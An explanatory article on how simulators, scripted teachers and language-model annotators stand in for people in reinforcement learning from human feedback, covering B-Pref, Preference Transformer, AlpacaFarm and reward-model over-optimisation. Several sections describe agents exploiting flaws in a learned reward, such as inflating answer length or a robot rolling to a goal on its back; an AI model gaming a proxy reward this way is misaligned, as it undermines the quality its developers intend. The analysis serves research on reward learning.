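# Simulated and scripted users in reinforcement learning from human feedback

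## What people do in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what a simulator replaces

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or making a simulated robot do a convincing backflip. People compare samples of the model's output, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model, called the agent, to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes how the method draws on economics, philosophy and optimal control.

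All of this takes a great deal of human attention, often more than researchers can get. In those cases, they replace the person with a simulator, a program that judges outputs, converses with the agent or does both.

### The training loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. The software sent a contractor pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each clip one or two seconds long. The contractor picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. A preference label is a record of which of two outputs someone judged better. A neural network called the reward model learned from these labels to score any stretch of behaviour, and the agent trained by trial and error to raise that score. The software then sent clips of the new behaviour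 to the contractors, and the cycle repeated.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to the language model InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 labelled pairs.

Both projects turned choices into scores with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A and r(B) for the score of output B. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers A:

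P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores reply A at 2 and reply B at 1. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that a person will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Chess ratings work the same way, and a gap of one unit in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

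Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the example, the training loss on the label is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picked A, and about 1.31 if they picked B. A choice that the model rated as less probable therefore changes the scores more.

The formula simplifies people considerably by treating every choice as a noisy reading of a single score. Christiano and colleagues thought that people also make mistakes when the answer is obvious, so they assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95. Lambert objects on more basic grounds in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. He argues that preferences shift with context and framing and can be circular, and that one score has to combine honesty, tone, length and taste.

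In the last step the agent trains to make the following quantity as large as possible, where x is the prompt and y the agent's response:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the agent now gives the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as probable and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, about 0.23. The average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the agent's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so practitioners call this a KL penalty. They need it because the reward model was trained on a limited range of outputs, and a high score far outside that range may not reflect real quality. Over-optimisation means pushing the learned score up until real quality falls.

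Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, still need the comparisons but train the agent on them directly, without a separate reward model.

The reward model already stands in for people in ordinary RLHF. Christiano and colleagues introduced it because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to score all of it would cost far too much. With a reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The reward model does most of the scoring, but it learns how to score from human feedback. A simulator replaces the people who give that feedback.

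### Three human jobs

With a chat assistant, people may supply the preference labels, write the user's turns, and judge whether the finished conversation got the user what they came for. One person or several can do these tasks.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the first two jobs to the same crowdworkers. A worker opened a conversation, read two candidate replies at each turn, picked one and carried on from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers picked the more helpful reply in ordinary sessions, which improved the conversation, and the more harmful one in adversarial sessions, which made it worse. The researchers came to believe that this difference made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Because each conversation continues from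 the chosen reply, a program that took over only the labelling would also change the conversations.

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who were trying out earlier models. Contractors who had never met those customers ranked the responses. They had to infer what each customer wanted from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that these inferences may have been wrong.

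Human judgement is also not a fixed standard for evaluating a program. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers in the Bai project agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and found that the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A simulator that caught every dead link would judge replies better than those workers did, but it would imitate them less accurately. A developer therefore has to know whether the job requires good judgement or fidelity, meaning how closely a simulator matches the people it represents.

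### Why human data runs short

The obvious reason to replace people with a simulator is that human data is expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract at around $500,000. The data arrives in several batches, and much of the first batches is thrown out while the goals and method are still being worked out. Vendors have limited supply and favour customers with big budgets or well-known names. The pool of good workers can also be small. Early in the Bai project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data.

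People also give feedback slowly compared with the speed of training. The contractors who watched robot and Atari clips needed three to five seconds per comparison, and two long written answers take much longer to read. When Bai and colleagues fed fresh conversations back into training, they updated their models about once a week for about five weeks.

Simulated users also make experiments easier to repeat. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, a monograph on testing search engines, recommenders and conversational assistants, point out that the same person will not behave the same way twice, because they learn something from the first session. Researchers who run several rounds need new participants each time to avoid fatigue and learning effects, so two systems never face quite the same users. A researcher can reset a simulated user before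 each run. Balog and Zhai suggest that simulation may be the only way to run reproducible experiments on a system that helps someone through a whole task. They seem right about reproducibility, though an unrealistic simulator will repeat its errors in every run.

The remaining reason is risk. An agent early in training may give people bad or harmful replies, and a company that tests a weak version on live customers may lose some of them.

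### Replacing one job at a time

Suppose an online shop is training an agent to handle returns. A customer bought a kettle as a wedding present, and it arrived with a cracked lid. She wants a replacement before Saturday, or a refund if the shop can't manage that. In her first message, she says only that the kettle is broken. The agent drafts two replies, one offering an immediate refund and one asking whether she would like a replacement and by when. A labeller picks the second. The customer says she needs a replacement before Saturday, and the agent books a courier. Afterwards, a reviewer reads the conversation and decides whether it went well.

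The shop could keep the real customer and the human reviewer and let a language model choose between the two drafts. That model is a simulated annotator, meaning a language model or reward model that supplies judgements in place of a human. In one setup in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the prompt told a language model that it was an expert rater and asked it to score summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 10. The score then served as the reward in training. Where the true reward is already known, as with a game score, a scripted teacher can compute the label by a fixed rule. Christiano and colleagues used one for comparison, and it always chose the clip with the higher true score. The training algorithm runs the same way whether or not the labels come from a human. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a single loop for both, with a labeller that is "human or synthetic".

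The shop could instead keep the labeller and the reviewer and replace the customer with a user simulator, a program that receives a note with the facts (cracked lid, wedding on Saturday, refund as second best) and writes her messages. The simulator may be a role-played user, which is a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a customer, or a fine-tuned user model, which developers have trained on real users' messages. Older user simulators follow hand-written rules or statistical models and mostly choose from a short list of actions, as Balog and Zhai (2025) describe in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*.

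The customer and the labeller could also both be real, with a program replacing the reviewer. The program might check the order database for a replacement due before Saturday, or it might be a language model that reads the transcript and grades it. The database check is exact about delivery dates, but it would also pass a conversation in which the agent was rude and took twenty messages to arrange the replacement.

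A person or a program can do each job, so there are eight possible arrangements, seven of which include a simulator. A phrase like "simulated feedback" could describe most of those seven.

### Why a conversation is harder to simulate than a label

A labeller chooses between two outputs, so researchers can give the same pairs to people and to a program and count how often their choices agree. A wrong label can make the reward model less accurate, but it doesn't change the next pair to be labelled. The reinforcement learning in the InstructGPT project was similarly simple. The agent received one prompt and wrote one response, and the episode ended once the reward model had scored it.

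In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions, and the transition function is the rule that determines what follows each action. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that in a conversation the user is the transition function. Write oₜ for the conversation up to the user's latest message and aₜ for the agent's reply. The next observation, oₜ₊₁, is oₜ and aₜ followed by the user's next message. The choice of simulator therefore determines which situations the agent practises on. Role-playing language models tend to write predictable replies, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. If the simulated kettle customer always answers the agent's question promptly and in full, the agent gets no practice with customers who ignore the question.

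A recording of a real conversation shows only how the user replied to what was actually said. If the old agent in a shop's log asked a question and a new agent offers a refund instead, the log has no reply to the offer, so a person or a program has to supply one. The program is also harder to check, because many next messages would be plausible and the log contains at most one of them.

Suh and colleagues give each simulated conversation an intent, a short summary of what the user is trying to achieve. The user simulator and the language models that score the conversation receive the intent, but the agent receives only the messages. Real users, too, often start with a vague request and express only part of what they want in any one message. If a simulator states its whole intent in the first message, this difficulty disappears, and an agent can do well without learning to ask what the user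 wants. The prompt for the simplest role-played user in the study therefore instructs the model to avoid too much detail. The set-up has one advantage over human labelling of other people's prompts, because the judge has a written statement of the goal and does not have to guess it.

### Two questions to ask of a simulated result

Readers deciding whether to believe a result from simulated people should ask which human task the program performed and what claim depends on that substitution.

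In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models to supply preference labels for training and to pick winners in testing. The user's messages were fixed written instructions, so nobody had to simulate a conversation. They said they aimed to compare training methods cheaply, not to train a good model on simulated data. They needed the simulated labels to rank the methods in the same order as human labels would, which a simulator can do even if it is wrong about many individual pairs. They tested whether the rankings matched by also running the methods on human labels.

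Suh and colleagues wanted to know how well an assistant trained with simulated users would serve real ones. They could not answer that with a score from another program, so they ran a user study in which 283 people said which of the trained assistants they preferred.

| Work | Feedback in training | User's side in training | Test of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, or a scripted teacher for comparison | None | The task's true reward, where one existed |
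| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors | Prompts from customers and contractors | Mainly contractors' preferences |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' choices in live chats, plus benchmarks |
| Dubois and colleagues | Language models, with human labels in parallel runs | Fixed instructions | Language models, with human judges in parallel |
| Suh and colleagues | Language models | Language models | People in live chats, plus automated tests |

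A simulator can be realistic enough to support one claim but not another. If the shop reports that its agent resolves 90% of returns with simulated customers and expects the same from real ones, the simulated customers have to hesitate, misread and give up about as often as real customers do. If it reports only that the agent sometimes books two couriers when a customer changes her mind, one simulated customer who changes her mind believably is enough to show the fault.

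## Scripted teachers that label behaviour from a known reward

Researchers who build a practice task for reinforcement learning usually write a reward function for it, such as a formula that rewards a simulated robot for every metre it walks. To study learning from preferences on the same task, they can hide the formula from the agent and give it to a scripted teacher, which compares two clips of behaviour and labels the one that earned more reward as better. The agent learns only from these labels. After training, the researchers use the formula to measure how much reward the agent earns.

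### Why researchers hide a reward they already have

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark, or standard set of tasks and scores, for learning from preferences. It uses scripted teachers so that other researchers can test algorithms quickly. A script can label as many pairs as needed, and it gives the same answers when someone repeats the experiment with the same random seed.

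A scripted teacher also makes it possible to measure exactly how much of the reward function an agent has learned. Human labels don't allow this, because a person's reward function is unknown. With a script, Lee and colleagues can divide the agent's return (the total reward it earns) by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. An agent that earns 800 points where the directly trained one earns 1,000 scores 0.8.

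Hiding the reward takes some work because the task itself can reveal it. Many robot simulations end an attempt when the robot falls over, so an agent could learn that falling is bad without any labels. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings and added a penalty to the hidden reward instead. They also removed the usual penalty for large motor forces, so that the script wouldn't label clips using forces that a person watching couldn't see.

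### The B-Pref teachers

The simplest scripted teacher never errs. Lee and colleagues thought it unrealistic to test only with such a teacher, since people choose irrationally in many ways. They wrote one with five adjustable settings. For each pair of clips, it works through these steps:

1. If both clips earned less than a threshold δ_skip, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.
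2. If the two returns differ by less than δ_equal, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a choice at random, with better odds for the better clip.
4. With probability ε, it reverses the choice it has just drawn, to imitate an accidental error.

The odds in step 3 come from the Bradley–Terry formula with two additions, β and γ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) = γ^(H−1)·r₁ + γ^(H−2)·r₂ + … + r_H

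Here r₁ to r_H are the rewards at the clip's H steps. The setting β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, and γ controls how much the early steps count.

Suppose clip A earned 10 and clip B earned 9, with γ at 1 so that every step counts equally. When β is 1, the teacher picks A with probability 0.73, as it would for any one-point gap in the original formula. When β is 0, it picks either clip with equal probability, and as β grows it approaches the perfect teacher. If ε is 0.1, the teacher can end up with A by drawing A and keeping it (0.73 × 0.9) or by drawing B and reversing it (0.27 × 0.1), for a total probability of about 0.68. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, the returns would be 100 and 90, and a β of 1 would make the teacher pick A more than 99.99% of the time before any reversals.

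When γ is below 1, later steps count for more, as they might for a viewer who mostly remembers the end of a clip. Take two clips with rewards (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Their plain totals are 5 and 4, so the perfect teacher picks the first. With γ at 0.5, each step counts half as much as the next, so the weights are ¼, ½ and 1. The totals become 2.25 and 2.75, and the order reverses. Lee and colleagues used a milder γ of 0.9, which would keep the first clip ahead, 4.33 to 3.71. But even 0.9 heavily discounts the early steps of longer clips. In a clip of 100 steps, the last ten would carry about 65% of the weight.

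Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time and tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms performed well when the teacher skipped pairs or declared ties. On a four-legged walking task, such a teacher even produced better agents than one that labelled every pair correctly. Both algorithms often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong labels, either by making noisy choices with β at 1 or by reversing one label in ten. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single setting may match a real person, and suggest that others combine several.

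### What happened when people labelled the same tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human labels and on scripted ones. On most of the robot tasks, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a scripted one. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer scripted labels.

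Some tasks did not fit this pattern. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels clearly beat scripted ones. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and this guided the agent better than the hidden reward's small bonus for staying upright. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely learns that passing is the goal. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and their agent outscored one trained on the game's true reward. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

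Each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results average three or five runs, so the small differences mean little. Christiano and colleagues suspected other causes besides careless labelling. Contractors were inconsistent with one another, and they worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate their labels in a narrow range of situations.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much random labelling mistakes could explain the relatively poor performance of agents trained on human labels. Their human labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs. When the researchers added random mistakes to scripted labels at the same rate, scores fell considerably in Montezuma's Revenge but only a little in most games. Mistakes therefore account for part of the poor performance, but in most games something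 else about the human labels must have mattered more.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled three-second clips of simulated robots and compared their labels with those of a perfect scripted teacher. The labels often disagreed on every group of tasks. In one pair of clips from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way to a goal, the human labeller considered the direction the robot was moving and the script did not. In another pair, the script picked the robot closer to the goal, although that robot had flipped over. On a two-legged walking task, the script did not account for a robot falling.

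The researchers did the labelling themselves, following written instructions to mark down a robot that fell or headed the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal, so careless or untrained labelling is an unlikely explanation. The hidden reward left out things the researchers cared about and could see on the screen.

Kim and colleagues then trained agents with three kinds of reward model. The single-step model scores each moment separately, while the recurrent model also uses earlier moments. Their own model, Preference Transformer, uses earlier moments too and learns which moments matter most. The table gives average scores, with success rates in per cent for the robot arm.

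| Tasks | Labels | Single-step model | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| AntMaze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Locomotion | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On locomotion, the recurrent model does better with scripted labels, while Preference Transformer does better with human labels. The evidence for this reversal is weak because it depends on one of the four locomotion datasets. On that dataset, Preference Transformer scored 39 with scripted labels, with a standard deviation of 29 over eight runs. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer leads with either kind of label.

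The two simpler models lost roughly 15 points each on locomotion when people replaced the script. But the scores measure the hidden reward, the same formula the script used for its labels, so an agent that learned from people to walk more steadily could lose points for walking more slowly. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared finished agents by eye, and preferred the ones trained with their model.

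An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They combined Preference Transformer with two algorithms for training the agent. Human and scripted labels gave similar results with one algorithm, but with the other, performance fell sharply when scripted labels replaced human ones. Both combinations learned the reward in the same way, so the choice of training algorithm can determine whether the source of the labels matters. They left out AntMaze because of a serious bug in its code, which is a reason to put less weight on the AntMaze scores in the table.

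Scripted labels differ from human labels in more ways than being easier, so a method may work with either kind and fail with the other.

### Advisers who comment while the agent learns

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person watches the agent practise and gives praise, criticism or a suggested action. Researchers often simulate this person. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) collects findings on how real people give feedback. They respond after a delay, which is longer for some people than for others. Over time they give less feedback, and less of it is positive. Some use praise to tell the agent what to do next, while the software treats it as an evaluation of what the agent has just done. A script that computes its advice from the current situation shows none of these behaviours unless a programmer adds them.

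People also change their feedback as the agent progresses, though the studies in the survey disagree about how. One found that people praised the agent more when they saw it improving, while another found that they praised it less as it took up their advice. Human feedback also arrives with a delay, and in an experiment with a system called Deep TAMER, small changes to the assumed timing of that feedback had a large effect on performance. Testing with a simulated adviser that answers instantly would not reveal this weakness.

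This evidence is indirect, because it describes human advisers without testing simulated ones in the same experiment, but it gives a reason to doubt results that rest on simulated advisers alone. The survey describes one algorithm that learns from criticism and outperformed its rivals, but only with a simulated oracle giving the criticism. In other researchers' trials with people, a method that learns from suggested actions needed less training time than this algorithm and gave people a better experience.

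Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that stores and reuses advice. They expected human advice to contain errors from negligence, misunderstanding, delay and malice, and a stored error could mislead the agent repeatedly. The agent therefore relies less on advice as it gets older. A researcher who tested such an agent only with a flawless oracle might not see why it needs this safeguard.

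### Why random mistakes do not make a script human

Suppose people and a perfect script disagree on 20 of every 100 pairs of clips. In all 20, the script picks a robot that has fallen over near the goal, and people pick one that is still walking but further away. A researcher who knows only the rate of disagreement might reverse a random 20% of the script's labels. The new labels depart from the hidden reward as often as people's do, but mostly on different pairs. The fallen robot still wins about 16 of its 20 comparisons, though people would never pick it in those pairs. About 16 of the other 80 labels, on which people and the script agreed, are now wrong too.

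Over a thousand similar pairs, the random reversals average out, and the reward model learns that being near the goal matters more than staying upright, while with human labels it learns the opposite. In general, if the script picks a clip with probability P, reversing labels at random with probability ε changes this to ε + (1 − 2ε)P. For any ε below one half, the clip that the script was more likely to pick remains the more likely choice.

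Some learning methods assume that labelling errors are random. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares each label with the reward model's prediction, discards labels that strongly disagree with it, and reverses those that disagree most. It clearly outperformed earlier methods in tests where a script supplied the labels and reversed some of them at random, and Cheng and colleagues report that it also suits non-expert human labellers better. The filter makes sense when the labels that disagree with the model are accidental errors. But if the model has learned to value nearness to the goal, the first human labels that mark down a fallen robot will also disagree with its predictions, and the filter could discard the labels the model most needs to learn from.

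A programmer could add a rule against fallen robots to the script, and the written instructions that Kim and colleagues followed come close to such a rule. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and more scripted labels won't reveal it.

### How a wrong model of people distorts the reward

Every method that learns a reward from people assumes something about how they choose. The learners in B-Pref assume the Bradley–Terry formula with equal weight on every step. This assumption is always somewhat wrong for real people, but it is exactly right for a scripted teacher with β at 1 and the other settings switched off, because that teacher chooses by the same formula.

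Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much such an error matters when the learner is given demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, rather than preference labels. The reasoning is similar, because the learner still looks for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable under its assumed model of the person.

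They first proved a discouraging theorem about tasks with continuous actions. Whatever actions the learner has recorded, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model assumes but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. In a simplified version of their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. The learner sees 0.9 and infers that the person likes high numbers. The person might actually prefer low numbers but have an odd tendency to pick numbers in a tiny band around 0.9. If the band is narrow enough, the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts.

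This requires a quirk in exactly the place where the learner happens to look, and Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice. Their second theorem rules such quirks out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never switch their preference to vanilla. Under this assumption,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π*‖π̃)]

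Here θ* stands for the numbers that define the person's true reward, and θ̃ for the learner's estimate of them. The person's real behaviour is π*, the assumed model is π̃, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the situations the person reaches. The constant c is larger when behaviour identifies the reward more precisely. If c is 2 and the average divergence is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.1, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

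Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the reward improved as the researchers shifted its model of the pilot from near-perfect towards the imitated players. This is encouraging for efforts to build better models of people, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates the assumption behind their bound, and they warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could infer a disastrous reward without knowing it.

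The theorem limits the error in the reward but not the harm an agent does by pursuing that reward, because some environments magnify small errors. For example, a reward model that slightly undervalues staying upright may do no harm on level ground, where walking is the robot's quickest way to the goal. But if the goal is at the bottom of a slope, the robot may learn to roll there on its back.

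## Simulating preference labels with language models and reward models

A scripted teacher can only apply a reward function that someone has already written. Nobody has written one that measures how funny a poem is or how helpful an answer is, so researchers who want artificial labels for text get them from a model. They either instruct a language model to pick the better of two answers, or score both with a reward model trained on human labels and pick the one with the higher score.

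Some researchers use simulated preference labels to predict how an experiment with human labellers would turn out, and others use them to train an agent for people to use. Dubois and colleagues tried both with AlpacaFarm and found that the labels that worked best for one purpose worked badly for the other.

### How AlpacaFarm imitates a pool of crowdworkers

The researchers first trained LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 10,000 demonstrations of good answers. They then sampled pairs of answers from it for 10,000 new instructions and had both crowdworkers and simulated annotators label the pairs.

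The researchers gave 34 crowdworker applicants a short labeling test and kept the 16 who agreed best with the researchers' own labels. They later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which made the remaining group's labels slightly more like a language model's.

The simulated pool had 13 annotators, each a different prompt to one of three OpenAI models. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used an older model, Davinci003. The prompts differed in their worked examples and output format, and two told GPT-4 to favour long or short answers. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers in each pair because the models tended to choose whichever came first. For training, they also reversed 25% of the labels at random, since the same person may label the same pair differently each time. They did not reverse any labels when they used the pool to judge finished agents.

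Without reversals, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. A thousand labels cost $12 from the pool and $300 from crowdworkers. The pool also shared some of the crowdworkers' preferences. It chose the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for crowdworkers, and answers containing lists 63% of the time, compared with 69% for crowdworkers.

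If the pool's labels match the human majority 65% of the time, randomly reversing a quarter of them lowers agreement to about 58% (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25). Dubois and colleagues accepted this because random reversals don't favour any particular kind of answer.

### Whether the same methods win with people

To compare the rankings, Dubois and colleagues measured each agent by its win rate, the percentage of instructions on which judges preferred its answer to Davinci003's.

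| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024: draw 1,024 answers, return the one the reward model scores highest | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration: train the agent on best-of-n winners | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| 52,000 demonstrations, no preference labels | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, no preference labels (the starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
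| Binary FeedME: train on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The two columns rank the six models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. Only the two models trained purely on demonstrations swap places. Including models trained by other groups, such as GPT-4, raises the correlation to 0.98. Some of those are easy to rank, since GPT-4 beat Davinci003 most of the time and the original LLaMA rarely did.

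This is good evidence that the simulator can identify the better method, but it rests on few cases. Only four of the six models learned from preference labels. Two other methods did badly in simulation, so the researchers never tried them with human judges, and the experiment couldn't have revealed a method that works only with human labels. The best settings also differed, with PPO needing a KL penalty of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. A researcher could choose PPO based on the simulation but would have to tune it again for human labels.

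### The annotator that hid over-optimisation

A single GPT-4 prompt would have been a simpler simulator than the pool, and it agreed with people at least as well. But its labels were far more consistent than people's. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the pool with reversals and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt.

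Agents trained on human labels and judged by humans improved as they raised the learned reward, then got worse as they raised it further. Labels from the noisy pool reproduced this over-optimisation. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate kept climbing and best-of-1024 appeared much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results. Relying on those labels would have led researchers to train for too long and choose the wrong method.

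Most of the effect came from the random reversals. When the researchers used all 13 annotators without reversals, over-optimisation did not appear. They tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. Because they adjusted the simulator until it showed the effect, its match with people is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

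Random reversals make a preference harder to detect. Suppose 60% of labels favour answers with examples. Reversing a random quarter of the labels lowers that share to 55%, and detecting the smaller margin with the same confidence takes about four times as many labels. A reward model trained on 10,000 such labels therefore estimates people's preferences less accurately, and an agent can exploit its mistakes sooner.

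### A faithful simulator can be a poor teacher

Dubois and colleagues then had people judge agents that had trained on simulated labels.

| PPO training labels | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | 44% |
| Noisy pool of 13 annotators | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

Each figure has a standard error of just under two points, so training on the noisy pool made no detectable difference. GPT-4's labels produced a little over half the improvement that human labels did.

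A developer who uses a simulator to predict when training on human labels will start to go wrong needs its labels to be as inconsistent as people's. If the goal is instead to train a good agent, the developer should remove that inconsistency, because it only makes the reward harder to learn.

An agent's quality doesn't depend only on how noisy its training labels are. Human labels were much noisier than GPT-4's but still produced the best agent, presumably because they reflected preferences that GPT-4 missed. The comparison somewhat favours human labels, because the same small group of crowdworkers supplied the training labels and judged the results.

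### Letting a reward model define the truth

Studying over-optimisation with human judges is expensive. Testing a single agent in AlpacaFarm cost $242, and tracing a curve requires many tests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the judges with a reward model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Smaller reward models, called proxies, were trained on these labels. The researchers then optimised an agent's answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

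They measured how far optimisation had moved the agent by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial agent:

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of answers drawn:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, so d is about 2.4. For reinforcement learning, the researchers had to estimate the divergence during training.

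With the initial agent's average gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gold score. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate at which optimisation improves the score, and β determines how quickly that improvement fades. Each method has its own values of α and β, which also depend on the proxy.

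The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the distance at which the maximum occurs, though one caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This corresponds to a divergence of 6.25, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the whole gain has disappeared, although that would take about 200 billion answers. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

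Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable because it implies an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point.

Larger proxy reward models and more labels both reduced over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

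### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy is enough to make its scores too optimistic. Suppose the proxy score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average true quality is:

E[X | score = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If X and Z vary equally, an answer that scores 2 has an average true quality of 1. Answers with higher scores are still better on average, but their true quality rises only half as much as their score.

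Noise of this kind cannot make quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training pairs, the proxy might learn to reward length, and optimisation could then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps. In AlpacaFarm, the starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 roughly doubled that to 570.

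The two projects' results seem to conflict over whether over-optimisation requires noisy labels. AlpacaFarm produced it only when some labels were randomly reversed, while Gao and colleagues produced it with the gold model's perfectly consistent labels. A likely explanation is that over-optimisation appears whenever the reward model is poor enough, and either noisy labels or a small proxy can make it poor. AlpacaFarm's reward model had seven billion parameters, more than any proxy Gao and colleagues tested. Trained on clean labels, it may have been good enough that 1,024 answers were too few to reveal its faults.

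### What carries over from a gold model to people

The general shape of the curve carries over to human feedback, since AlpacaFarm found the same rise and fall with human labels and judges. The values of α and β are less likely to carry over, because a gold model differs from people in several ways.

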